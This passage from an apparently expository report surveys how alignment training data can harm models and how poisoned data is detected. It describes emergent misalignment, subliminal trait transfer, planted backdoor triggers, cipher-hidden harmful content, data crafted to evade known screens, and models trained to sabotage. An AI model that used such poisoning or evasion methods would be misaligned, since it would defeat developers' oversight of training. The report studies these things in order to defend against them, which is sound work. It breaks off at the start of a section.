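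One objection is that choosing the raters and weights is itself a value judgement. Suppose 80 people under 65 and 20 people over 80 label the care question. In the younger group, 40% prefer answer A, which favours independence, and in the older group 80% do.

| How the developer counts | Share for answer A | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One vote per person | 48% | B (safety) |
| Equal weight for each age group | 60% | A (independence) |
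| Only people over 80 | 80% | A (independence) |

The labels are the same in all three rows. Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant, in *There are no solutions, only trade-offs*, study how such ways of combining labels affect safety data. Developers make this choice even when they don't present it as one. According to Buyl and colleagues, OpenAI selected labellers for an early project partly by how well they agreed with its own researchers, while Anthropic largely let crowd workers follow their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful.

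Kraus and Kroll argue that when users need to agree with a model's decisions, the data should represent those users. That rule is sensible for a tool that summarises meetings. In the care question, the user is the daughter, but her mother would have to move and may never use a chatbot. A perfectly representative sample of users could leave out most people in the mother's position. A very large user base doesn't remove the problem either. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference."

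The objection is right, but it is also a reason to record raters' backgrounds. A program can then recount the labels under several plausible weightings of the raters and list the pairs whose winner changes. The developer can give those pairs to someone with the authority to decide and record that person's reasons, or replace both answers with a better one. In the mother's case, a better answer might explain the risks of each option and suggest that the daughter discuss them with her mother.

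## Harmless-looking data with harmful effects

Training on a dataset can make a model worse even when the files are sound, the provenance is complete, the labels match the answer key, and someone with the authority to do so has settled the value judgements. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and the model uses the same weights for everything it does. Training it towards one answer can therefore change its answers to unrelated questions. These changes depend on the model as well as the record, so reading the record can't always reveal them.

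Researchers usually study the effect with data they have made flawed on purpose, but a developer could produce similar data by accident, with no attacker involved.

### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained on data with a narrow flaw starts behaving badly in a broad range of situations. In the original experiment, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security holes and no warning about them. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

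*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports that training on bad advice in any of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, also made models broadly misaligned. Good advice on the same subjects didn't. Reinforcement learning had the same effect when the grader rewarded wrong answers, so a faulty grader can make a model misaligned as well as less accurate. Data written by people seemed less dangerous. Models trained on such data became broadly misaligned only if they also became slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned beforehand.

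The flaws in these cases are visible. A security specialist would reject the code, and a mechanic would reject the advice. But neither could tell from the records how far the damage would spread, so a reviewer might accept a batch of bad car advice as a minor nuisance.

### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output seems to have nothing to do with the trait. The standard experiment has five steps:

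1. Give a model, the teacher, a system prompt telling it that it loves pandas.
2. Ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
3. Delete every output that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on what remains, without the teacher's prompt.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal, and compare it with a control student whose teacher had no such prompt.

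Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría repeated the work on models that anyone can download, training each student on 10,000 outputs. Students picked up preferences for politicians more strongly than preferences for animals. One student mentioned Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control.

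They also trained a classifier to tell the panda teacher's numbers from the control teacher's. Its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was 0.53. This is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen sequence from the panda teacher a higher score than one from the control teacher, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The classifier was simple, and the two sets must differ somehow because the students diverged. But if a statistical comparison barely detects the difference, a reviewer reading lists of numbers is unlikely to spot it. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) calls the patterns invisible to human inspection and proposes using the model itself to find them.

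Filters that look for a trait don't stop it from passing to a student model. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), keyword rules and a GPT-4.1 judge removed every reference they could find to the teacher's favourite animal, but students still picked up the preference in all eight new tasks. Ordinary prose can carry a trait too. In *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (2026), paraphrases that had passed a strict test for faithfulness to the original raised a student's preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to the preference, and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference.

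Researchers disagree about how much this matters outside the laboratory. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trace the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing the model and training a small add-on. The effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student, trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers with Qwen's default system prompt, named wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested with that prompt. With an empty prompt, it named them in only 12.9%, not far above the untrained model's 8.9%. Some models seem immune. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in Ministral 8B, and Nief and colleagues found none in Llama 3.1.

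Subliminal learning may pose little risk to a developer who trains all the weights. For anyone using LoRA, the effect's fragility makes traits less likely to transfer but also easier to miss, since a test with the wrong system prompt would have missed most of the wolf preference. The evidence that traits pass between different models is mixed, so it helps to know which model wrote the data. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests tracking provenance and testing the teacher for unwanted traits, because they are visible in the teacher's behavior but not in the data it generates.

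### Wrong answers that hurt nobody

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) studied answers that are false but contain nothing harmful. They had a model write wrong answers to questions about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and sports rules, then rewrite them three times to make them more wrong. They sorted the results into five levels. For a question about where to see the Eiffel Tower, Madrid is a level 1 answer, London is level 3, and an answer that has the tower floating in the Gulf of Mexico is level 5.

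The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, on each level of maths error and asked it questions on other subjects. After training on the mildest errors, 4% of its answers were misaligned, compared with more than 60% after training on the worst. Even the worst errors did little damage to its general ability.

The 4% may mean very little. In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) trained models on harmless preference data about aesthetics and toilet humour, and a judge classed 5.9% and 4.5% of the coherent answers, respectively, as misaligned. The comparison is rough because the models and judges differed, but neither rate is close to 60%.

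Villegas-Suarez and colleagues attribute the rise to a conflict between what the model learns to state and what it believes. They measured belief using the probabilities the model gave to true and false options in multiple-choice questions, and using a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity and estimates whether it represents a statement as true. The less the model believed the training answers beforehand, the more misaligned it became. After training, it gave wrong answers to open-ended questions but still favoured the true options in multiple-choice questions.

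In apparent contrast, Wang and colleagues found that training GPT-4o on subtly wrong advice misaligned it slightly more than training it on obviously wrong advice. The scoring may partly explain this. Models trained on the obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers, which the grader counted as incoherent rather than misaligned. Subtly bad advice can also be more dangerous to follow, whereas a wrong sum about a recipe is harmless whether the error is subtle or obvious.

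An answer key would catch wrong arithmetic, so Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also ran a test closer to routine work, in which each dataset changed a single fact. They took 12 facts that the model firmly believed, such as the result of the Brexit referendum, and wrote two false datasets for each. For the first Brexit dataset, they told the model writing the answers to answer incorrectly, as if Remain had won, and never to admit that this was false. For the second, they gave it a coherent history in which Remain had won and told it that it knew this to be true. They removed these instructions before training, leaving only the questions and answers.

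Both datasets taught the model to state the false fact, but the coherent history did less damage for at least 11 of the 12 facts. Models trained on the first kind of dataset were more misaligned when the probe still favoured the true fact more strongly. The correlation was 0.96, excluding Pluto, which didn't fit the pattern.

This is good evidence that something other than the false claim matters, but the conflict of beliefs may not explain the whole effect. At the same level of remaining belief, the coherent history still caused less misalignment. The experiment also resembles subliminal learning, since a model instructed to deceive wrote the answers and a copy of the same model was then trained on them. The wording of the answers could have passed some of the deceptive disposition to the copy. This possibility is hard to dismiss because Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used only LoRA.

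If the belief account is right, developers who update a model's knowledge could create the same conflict with true facts. A new fact can be true and still contradict what the model learned earlier, and it would pass a check against a reference answer. This is not yet established, because the experiments used only false facts.

### What content filters and persona vectors catch

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used seven of the facts and screened 400 answers from each dataset with both Meta's Llama Guard safety classifier and a GPT-4o judge that scored harm.

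| Data | Flagged by Llama Guard | Flagged by GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False facts, either version | at most 2.2% | at most 1.2% |
| Bad medical advice | 75.8% | 95.5% |
| Risky financial advice | 97.3% | 99.0% |
| Good medical advice | 18.3% | 0% |
| Prudent financial advice | 48.8% | 0% |

Both screens detect overt harm, and the false facts contain none. The last two rows show that Llama Guard's flags depend partly on the topic. If 50 of 1,000 pieces of financial advice were risky, it would flag about 49 of them and 464 of the 950 prudent ones, a precision of less than 10%.

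A classifier that only counts words told the two versions of the false facts apart with 89.3% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 59.6% on a fact it hadn't trained on, so it had mostly learned wording specific to each fact and would be little use on new data.

A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity associated with a trait, such as dishonesty. Before any training, software feeds the dataset through the model and measures how far the activity points in that direction, instead of judging the text itself. Chen and colleagues proposed using this measurement to flag suspicious datasets, and Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested it with eight traits.

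The method did detect falsehood. Within each subject, the dishonesty reading tended to rise with the wrongness of the answers, and both versions of the false facts scored higher than true ones on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness. But subjects started from different levels, and when the researchers pooled all four, the correlation between dishonesty readings and later misalignment fell to 0.05. No single threshold for dishonesty would work across a mixed dataset. (Readings for machiavellianism held up better, at 0.78, although this rests on only 20 datasets.)

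The vectors also didn't reliably show which version of a false fact would do more damage. For all seven facts, the more damaging version had higher readings for sycophancy, dishonesty and manipulativeness, but only the difference in sycophancy was statistically clear for every fact. That difference may just reflect the instruction to assert a claim without qualification. Developers must choose the traits in advance, so the method can't detect problems they haven't thought to look for.

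### Forecasting the damage

A more ambitious approach is to predict the result of training directly. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions about how likely fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset is to make a failure mode, such as sycophancy, meaningfully more common. The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes.

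The researchers trained the models and gave each one 200 multiple-choice questions per failure mode, asking each question 20 times. They counted a failure as having emerged if the rise in misaligned choices was statistically significant and exceeded the drift that harmless training causes in the same model. Many of the datasets were designed to look harmless. GPT-4o wrote answers with a subtle flaw, and the researchers kept only those that a GPT-5 monitor didn't flag as unsafe.

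Their forecaster uses four signals, all available before training:

- **Base rate:** how often this failure emerged in earlier training runs on other data.
- **Coherence:** how consistently the dataset pushes towards this failure. GPT-5 samples 100 to 200 of the 1,000 records and writes a short report, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores the push from 0 to 100.
- **Breadth:** the dataset's highest coherence score for any failure mode.
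- **Susceptibility:** how often the model already picks the misaligned answer.

A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, combines them:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

z = −1.97 + 0.96 × base rate − 0.50 × coherence + 2.40 × breadth − 0.19 × susceptibility

The formula uses each signal's distance from the average, in standard deviations. If all four signals are average, the forecast is 12%. If coherence and breadth are both one standard deviation higher, it is 48%. Breadth is built from the same scores as coherence and nearly duplicates it, which is why coherence can have a minus sign and why dropping it from the formula changes almost nothing.

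The researchers tested the forecaster on five models stronger than any it had learned from, using datasets it hadn't seen. It reached an AUROC of 0.801. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the frontier models asked directly for a forecast, reached 0.653.

Part of that lead comes from knowing the base rates. Base rates alone score 0.713, more than any directly prompted model, because some failures are much more common than others. But they can't help someone choose between two datasets, because the base rate for a single failure mode is the same for every dataset, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. Adding the model's susceptibility raises this to 0.70, and reading the data as well raises it to about 0.79, which is the best evidence that reading the data helps.

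The forecasts are still too inaccurate to be the only basis for approving or rejecting a dataset. On a test set with equal numbers of both outcomes, the forecaster was right 69.7% of the time. If it is equally accurate on both outcomes and the failure emerges in 22% of cases, as in the benchmark, about 39% of its warnings would be correct.

### Filtering UltraChat with the forecasts

Chen and colleagues also used the signals to choose which records to delete. In a set of 1,000 records, 250 showed sandbagging, here meaning deliberately weak coding help. A language model without the signals found 2% of those 250 records, or 9% with a more neutral prompt. With the signals, it still found only 21%.

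The more realistic test used 1,000 conversations that had passed content moderation, all from UltraChat, a public training dataset. The filter removed 244 of them. The table gives the average rise in misaligned choices after training, in percentage points, and compares the filter with deleting 244 conversations at random.

| Model | All 1,000 records | 244 removed by the filter | 244 removed at random |
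| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

The filter did better than random deletion on two models and worse on GPT-4.1. A fourth model, Qwen3.6-27B, had almost no misalignment to remove. Deleting records at random unexpectedly doubled the misalignment of Qwen3.5-4B, which suggests that chance differences between datasets or training runs can be as large as most of the filter's gains.

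Open-ended conversations also didn't establish whether filtering the data made the model's behaviour less concerning. An AI auditor held 1,500 conversations with each version of GPT-4.1, and a judge rated how concerning the model's behaviour was from 1 to 10. The average rating was 2.95 after training on all the data and 2.91 after training on the filtered data, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

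UltraChat may contain too little harmful data for filtering to show a benefit. When the researchers replaced 10% of the data with sycophantic business advice, filtering reduced the added misalignment by 26% on Qwen3.5-4B and 59% on Nemotron. A developer could reasonably use the forecasts to decide which datasets are worth a trial run, but there isn't yet a good case for using them to delete records from ordinary data.

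### Tracing a behaviour back to its records

Training-data attribution starts from a trained model's behavior and estimates how much each training record contributed to it. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a model that had become misaligned after training on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice.

1. They collected the model's answers to test questions, and a judge scored how misaligned each one was.
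2. Software calculated which change in the weights would make the misaligned answers more likely and the others less likely.
3. It calculated the change in the weights that each training record calls for.
4. Records whose change matched the one from step 2 got a high influence score.

To test the scores, they deleted a fifth of the data and retrained the model. The original model gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time, and deleting a random fifth barely changed that. Deleting the most influential fifth reduced the rate to about 40%, and deleting the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. When they deleted the fifth that a safety classifier, WildGuard, rated most harmful, the rate barely changed. How bad a record looks is therefore a poor predictor of how much it contributes to misalignment, at least when all the records are bad.

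A drop from 45% to 40% is modest for a fifth of the data. Even a model trained only on the low-influence records became misaligned, so it is sensible to discard all of a dataset this bad. Attribution seems more useful for finding a few bad sources in a large mixture.

The scores are also largely specific to one model. For career and education advice, the influence scores from two models were sometimes negatively correlated. Deleting records according to another model's scores still helped, but usually less. Paulo and colleagues couldn't establish why the influential records mattered. Those records were more often overconfident and clearly wrong, but selecting records by those qualities worked less well than selecting them by score. With subliminal data, finding the right records might not help anyone understand the problem, because a list of numbers has no visible connection to a love of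 pandas.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues point out that attribution can't screen data before training, because there is no behaviour to trace yet. A developer can train a small trial model and trace whatever goes wrong back to particular records, but the final model may be sensitive to different ones.

### What to test after training

Since no screen reliably predicts these effects, someone has to test the trained model. The experiments suggest what the tests should include:

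- **Questions far from the training data.** Bad car advice showed its worst effects in conversations about other things. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) recommends giving the same questions to a control model trained on sound data of the same kind, and measuring ability as well, because a damaged model can look misaligned.
- **Traits that nobody expects.** *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that a student can pick up a trait related to the teacher's, so testing only for the teacher's own trait can miss the effect. An overall score can hide differences too, since models with the same misalignment rate can misbehave in different ways.
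- **Belief in newly taught facts.** Both Brexit models stated that Remain had won, so asking them about the result wouldn't reveal which one had the bigger problem.
- **Prompts that resemble the training data,** including its system prompts, formats and subjects.

The last of these is easy to neglect, because a model can look fine without it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% good conversations. On the standard questions, it gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. When they used a system prompt to request answers in the form of a Python string, the rate rose to 22.3%.

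Further training on good data can hide the problem in the same way. Wang and colleagues found that 200 good examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. But Dubiński and colleagues found that models still gave misaligned answers to prompts with hints of code after further training on 10,000 good conversations.

Asking the standard questions more often wouldn't have exposed this. If a model gave 100 answers to each of eight questions and none were misaligned, we could be 95% confident that its true rate of misaligned answers was below about 0.4%, but only for those eight questions. Measuring the model's internal activity may help. Wang and colleagues found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that was active in every misaligned model they examined. Its activity sometimes rose before the sampled answers showed a problem. However, they measured it on a fixed set of prompts,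 so the measurement could also miss behaviour that depends on a cue those prompts lack.

A tester therefore needs to know what was in the training data, even after every record has passed inspection. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, but never to one who was bored on a road trip. A tester who hadn't seen the recipes would have had little reason to ask about fishing.

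## Detecting deliberately poisoned data

Researchers poisoned those fish recipes to study the effect on a model. An attacker who adds such records to a real dataset also wants them to go unnoticed, so a detection rate measured on the researchers' records may not hold for the attacker's.

Attackers choose what to submit, so how often a screen caught past attacks may not predict whether it will catch the next one. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026) that data written to evade a known screen can pass it. Developers therefore have a reason to keep the details of their screens private.

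Small numbers of bad records also matter more when they are planted deliberately. Preference training tolerates many random label errors because they push the model in no particular direction, but planted records all push it the same way. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, mixed 25 to 100 harmful records into datasets of 5,000. When the harmful records were answers hostile to Joe Biden, GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored close to the maximum for political bias. Across 24 open models, larger ones generally learned the harmful behaviour faster, though the Gemma 2 family seemed to do the opposite. A trial run on a small model may therefore understate the danger to a large one.

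A filter can catch most planted records and still leave enough to cause harm. If it removes 90% of 100 planted records, ten remain. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) confirmed that a model gave harmful answers after training on ten planted records and 990 ordinary ones, whereas ten wrong labels among thousands would do no measurable harm. Testing a batch on its own is also unreliable, because its effect can depend on the clean data around it, according to Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) in *Homeopathic Learning*.

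### Content moderation and clustering

Detectors look for different signals, and each one works only if its assumptions hold.

| Detector | Signal | Main assumptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Content moderation | Harmful text in a single record | The planted records look harmful |
| Clustering | Wording that recurs across answers | The planted answers share text, and a trusted model can answer the same prompts |
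| Influence functions | Records with an unusual effect on a trained model | The test questions bring out the planted behaviour |
| Auditing agent | Suspicious records, followed up by questioning the model | The agent notices a pattern and works out what to ask |
| Comparison of models | Changes in answers after training | The defender has the earlier model and tests the right task |

Egler and colleagues ran eight attack datasets through OpenAI's moderation service, which scans text for harmful content. The service flagged nothing in most of them. In the dataset with ten planted records, it flagged only ordinary ones, including a passage that begins "Death is a funny thing." The ordinary records came from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which the service flags 10.75% of records. A reviewer checking the flagged records would have read roughly a hundred without finding a planted one.

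Moderation is still useful despite that result, because the researchers had picked attacks whose individual records look harmless. Screens catch most bad medical and financial advice, for example. OpenAI also tests models after customers have trained them, and it disabled the GPT-4o models that Bowen and colleagues had trained on harmful answers. It blocked GPT-4o mini but not GPT-4o when the training used the political data.

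*Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses clustering to look for repetition, so the method doesn't depend on whether a record looks harmful. In the paper's tests, each planted translation ended with a stock phrase such as "Get out of my way!"

1. A small trusted model answers each prompt. If any sentence in the record's answer shares few word pairs with the trusted answer, the record becomes a suspect.
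2. Software sorts the suspects into groups with similar vocabulary.
3. It keeps the group whose answers vary most and deletes the others.

In the main tests, on two translation datasets and one question-answering dataset, the method caught 95.9–99.8% of the planted records with a false-alarm rate of 0.0%. Models trained on the remaining data never produced the planted phrases. In one test with fewer planted records, 1% of a sample of 10,000, the method caught only 65.4% of those that used a rare word as their cue, which would leave about 35 in the data.

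The third step assumes that the dataset contains planted records. On datasets without any, the software still removed 0.04%, 4.7% and 9.4% of the data, so a deletion isn't evidence of an attack.

Alignment data are also harder to cluster than translations. Two good replies to the person panicking about a presentation may share almost no word pairs, so comparing records with the trusted model's replies would make most of the good ones look suspicious. Chen, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended answers are a problem for their first step.

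### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training record were removed or given less weight. It is a form of attribution, the method researchers use to trace misalignment back to bad career advice. *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function* (Li, 2025) uses it to look for planted records without knowing what the attacker planted.

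Suppose an attacker has planted training records that teach a model to call any text positive if it mentions a certain name. Li measures each record's influence on some test texts, then reverses the meaning of those texts, for instance by putting "Not:" in front, and measures again. An ordinary record's influence should reverse too, but a planted record's should stay the same because the name is still in the text.

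One such rewording turned out to be nearly useless, so Li combined six. The test set had 1,000 records, 33 of them planted.

| Which records the method flags | Planted records found | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suspicious under one rewording | 33 | 3.5% |
| Influence varies most across six rewordings | 33 | 66% |
| Suspicious under several kinds of rewording | 30 | 100% |

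Since 3.3% of the records were planted, a precision of 3.5% is hardly better than picking at random. The combined versions did far better, but it isn't clear why. The original idea was that a planted record's influence stays the same, whereas one of the successful versions flags the records whose influence changes most.

A second test used GSM8K, a dataset with about 7,500 school maths problems for training, and 1% of the problems were planted. Of the 100 records that looked most suspicious, 15 were planted. Li removed all 100 and retrained the model, and the planted answer disappeared, although around 60 planted records must have stayed in. Defenders may therefore not need to find every planted record, but this test retrained only one small model, once.

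The method would be hard to use on a large alignment dataset. It needs a model already trained on the data. For the single-rewording test, Li chose the test texts that contained the planted words most often, and a real defender wouldn't know those words. On TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, the six-rewording version needed too much memory. A simpler version had a precision of 5.9% when 5% of the records were planted, again close to chance.

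The method is also slow. With a much smaller model, processing 1,000 records took up to four hours on one high-end chip. If the time grows in proportion to the number of records, 150,000 would take up to about 25 days.

### An agent that reads the data and questions the model

Some AI companies let customers upload a dataset and get back a model trained on it. Egler and colleagues built an agent to audit these training jobs. The agent is a language model that can use tools and decides what to investigate. It can read records, ask the model the same question before and after training, run Python code and request a summary of the whole dataset. It can also run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, either unchanged or adapted to a suspected attack. At the end, it gives the training job a risk score from 0 to 10.

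They tested the agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4, on eight attacks:

- two that tied harmful answers to a particular system prompt
- two that hid harmful content in a cipher
- one that mixed ten planted records into 990 ordinary ones
- two that used insecure code, one of them with a trigger, meaning a piece of text that switches the bad behaviour on
- one that used lists of numbers from a misaligned model, as in subliminal learning

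The five benign datasets used for comparison covered general instructions, helpful answers, proteins and disease, texts in Kashmiri, and insecure code that users had requested for teaching. With each set of tools, the agent audited each of the 13 trained models 20 times, for a total of 160 audits of attacks and 100 of benign jobs per set.

The table shows the share of attack audits that raised an alarm. The researchers set the score needed for an alarm so that 1% or 5% of the benign audits raised one.

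| What the agent could use | Detected at 1% false alarms | Detected at 5% false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions to the models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| The data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| The data and questions | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The data, questions and the adapted benchmark | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All of these and the summary | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All of these, the summary and Python | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Reading the data and questioning the model work well together because the agent can use the records to decide what to ask. In one audit of a cipher attack, the agent read three records, worked out the cipher and used it to send a harmful request to the original model and the trained one. The original model gave a confused reply, but the trained model answered. The trained models mostly looked safe when asked in plain English.

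The 1% column is much less reliable than it looks, because 1% of 100 benign audits is a single audit. A high score on one or two benign audits can cause swings as large as the apparent drop in detection from 47.7% to 4.2% with the summary and the apparent rise to 56.2% with Python. At 5% false alarms, the last three rows are within three points of one another. The adapted benchmark clearly helps, but the evidence that the other tools raise the overall detection rate is weak. The summary did help with one attack by leading the agent to the ten planted records it otherwise tended to miss.

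With all the tools and a 1% false-alarm rate, the agent caught every attack at least some of the time. It caught the number lists least often. When it did suspect them, it was often because it took the phrase "give only the numbers" for an attempt to get around the model's safeguards.

Pooling audits helped more than most of the tools. Egler and colleagues ran ten audits with only the data and questions, then gave the reports to another agent that could investigate further. This detected 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single audit with the same tools. A single audit cost about $1, so a pooled one would cost at least $10, far less than the $120 average cost of a training job.

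Some of the agent's false alarms pointed to a real weakness, even though there was no attack. Training on Kashmiri texts had made a model slightly more willing to answer harmful requests, and ordinary instruction data can also weaken safeguards. Other false alarms were harder to defend. For example, the agent gave the protein dataset high risk scores because it thought the data taught false medical information.

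Egler and colleagues conclude that attackers could still get past the agent too often for a company to rely on it. A newer model might do better, though attackers can use newer models too. Given the data and questions, OpenAI's o3 detected 16.6% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 20.3% for Claude, and the older Qwen 2.5 72B was worse at drawing out harmful behaviour. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of safety research, describes a benchmark of 56 models with hidden behaviours in which the investigating agent limited the results more than its tools did.

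### When most datasets are sound

Suppose a company receives 100,000 datasets and one in 1,000 is poisoned. With all its tools, the agent would catch 56 of the 100 poisoned datasets and raise false alarms on 999 of the 99,900 sound ones. Someone would have to investigate all 1,055 alarms, of which about 5% would be real. If the agent could only read the data, it would catch 23 poisoned datasets, and about 2% of its alarms would be real.

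The same agent is much more useful when there is already a reason for suspicion.

| Share of datasets poisoned | Caught per 100,000 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 56 | 999 | 5% |
| 1 in 100 | 562 | 990 | 36% |
| 1 in 10 | 5,620 | 900 | 86% |

A company could therefore save the full audit for datasets from new suppliers, or for those that a cheaper check has flagged.

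These figures assume a false-alarm rate of 1%. One false alarm in 100 audits is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 5%, and the 100 audits covered only five datasets. If the true rate were 5% and one dataset in 1,000 were poisoned, about one alarm in 90 would be real.

For half of the alarms to be real at that level of poisoning, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 1,800. Showing that an agent's rate is this low would require testing it on more than 5,000 different sound datasets without a single false alarm. The pooled audits raised no false alarms on five datasets, which is far too few to show this.

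Auditing the flagged datasets a second time would remove some false alarms, but fewer than if the two audits' errors were independent. If training on Kashmiri texts weakens a model's refusals, the second audit will probably find the same weakness.

### Auditing a model without its data

Two later studies are about what a defender can do without the training data, perhaps because the attacker has deleted the planted records. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) released about 800 models with planted behaviours, ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The defender can inspect a model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but not what triggers it.

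The most successful search tried about 24,000 words and ranked them by how often each one set off the behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. A real defender would probably do worse, because the researchers had put the trigger on the list of words to try.

A word can rank highly even if nobody planted it. One model was supposed to label harmful requests "unsafe", but 97% of randomly chosen words made it answer "safe". Also measuring how each word affects the link between the behaviour and the model's weights removed most of these false hits and kept nearly all the planted triggers. Hughes and colleagues also found that some planted behaviours shifted a model's TruthfulQA score by up to ten points compared with a clean copy. That shift is a useful warning sign if the defender has a clean copy, but the defender in their scenario doesn't have one.

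In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) study attacks that make a model insert certain content whenever it does a particular task, such as writing verse. They assume that the defender can query the model from before the suspect training. Their software compares the old and new models' word predictions on 141 tasks and picks the three tasks where the predictions differ most. It then looks for a phrase that appears in at least 60% of the new model's answers to a task and in none of the old model's.

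The second step is necessary because harmless training also changes a model's predictions. Across 216 poisoned models, each trained on 10 to 50 planted records and 1,000 ordinary ones, the audit worked better the more often the planted content appeared in answers. It raised few false alarms on clean models. It can find the targeted task only if it is on the defender's list.

*CANARY* (2026) uses a model's internal states instead of its answers, and reports detecting contamination at far lower levels than output-based classifiers can. Its datasets contained only synthetic medical advice, so it's unclear how well the method would work on a mixed alignment dataset.

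### How well people spot planted records

There is little evidence on how machines compare with human reviewers at detecting poisoned data. Egler and colleagues didn't make that comparison for their agent, and the closest measurements involve code or whole models. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) reports that in 11 AI safety research projects with sabotaged code, the best language model reached an AUROC of 0.77 (guessing scores 0.5), and people with help from a language model scored slightly lower.

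Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an auditing agent did better in a small test at Anthropic, identifying all three models that had learned to sabotage the company and flagging neither of the two benign ones. But the three sabotaging models had not learned to conceal the sabotage, and five models are too few to estimate an error rate.

Neither result shows how often someone reading training records would notice a planted one. Measuring that would require reviewers to read realistic datasets without knowing whether any records are planted. Until someone does this, a developer has no good basis for assuming that human review will catch what the software misses.

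### Why the text rarely shows intent

A reviewer who finds a harmful record may not be able to tell whether anyone meant harm. Bowen and colleagues designed their political dataset to represent an honest mistake, in which a company trains a model on news articles that happen to lean to one side. Someone who wanted to bias the model could supply the same records.

Software can also flag manipulation where there was none. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes an audit that used a language model to search for text designed to deceive other language models. It flagged 242 emails, about 4% of a collection from Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, although none had been written for that purpose. The paper still argues that such emails taught its phishing detector to associate odd formatting with legitimate mail, so text can mislead a model without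 anyone intending it.

Suppose an audit of personal-finance data finds 30 answers that recommend the same little-known investment fund. The same 30 answers, word for word, could have come from a contractor reusing a favourite answer, a script copying the fund's marketing page, or someone paying for the recommendations.

To tell these apart, an investigator needs to know which accounts submitted the answers and when, what instructions the contractors had, whether those accounts' other work shows the same pattern, and who would benefit. Tamper-proof tracking preserves some of this evidence, but it won't always be enough, because an attacker can steal an account and an employee can paste in a text without knowing who wrote it.

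The developer can remove the 30 records before finding out where they came from, because they are bad training data whatever their origin. The developer still needs to find the cause, since a faulty script has to be fixed and everything a bribed contractor submitted has to be rechecked. The cause also matters for fairness. If one dataset in 1,000 is poisoned, a company that treated every alarm from the auditing agent as proof of guilt would wrongly accuse about 18 customers for each attacker it caught.

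## Deciding what people should read, and how much

Experts can read only a small share of a dataset with 100,000 preference pairs. Looking for faults they can't recognise wastes their time, so a developer needs to know which faults readers tend to miss before choosing records for them.

### Faults that readers miss

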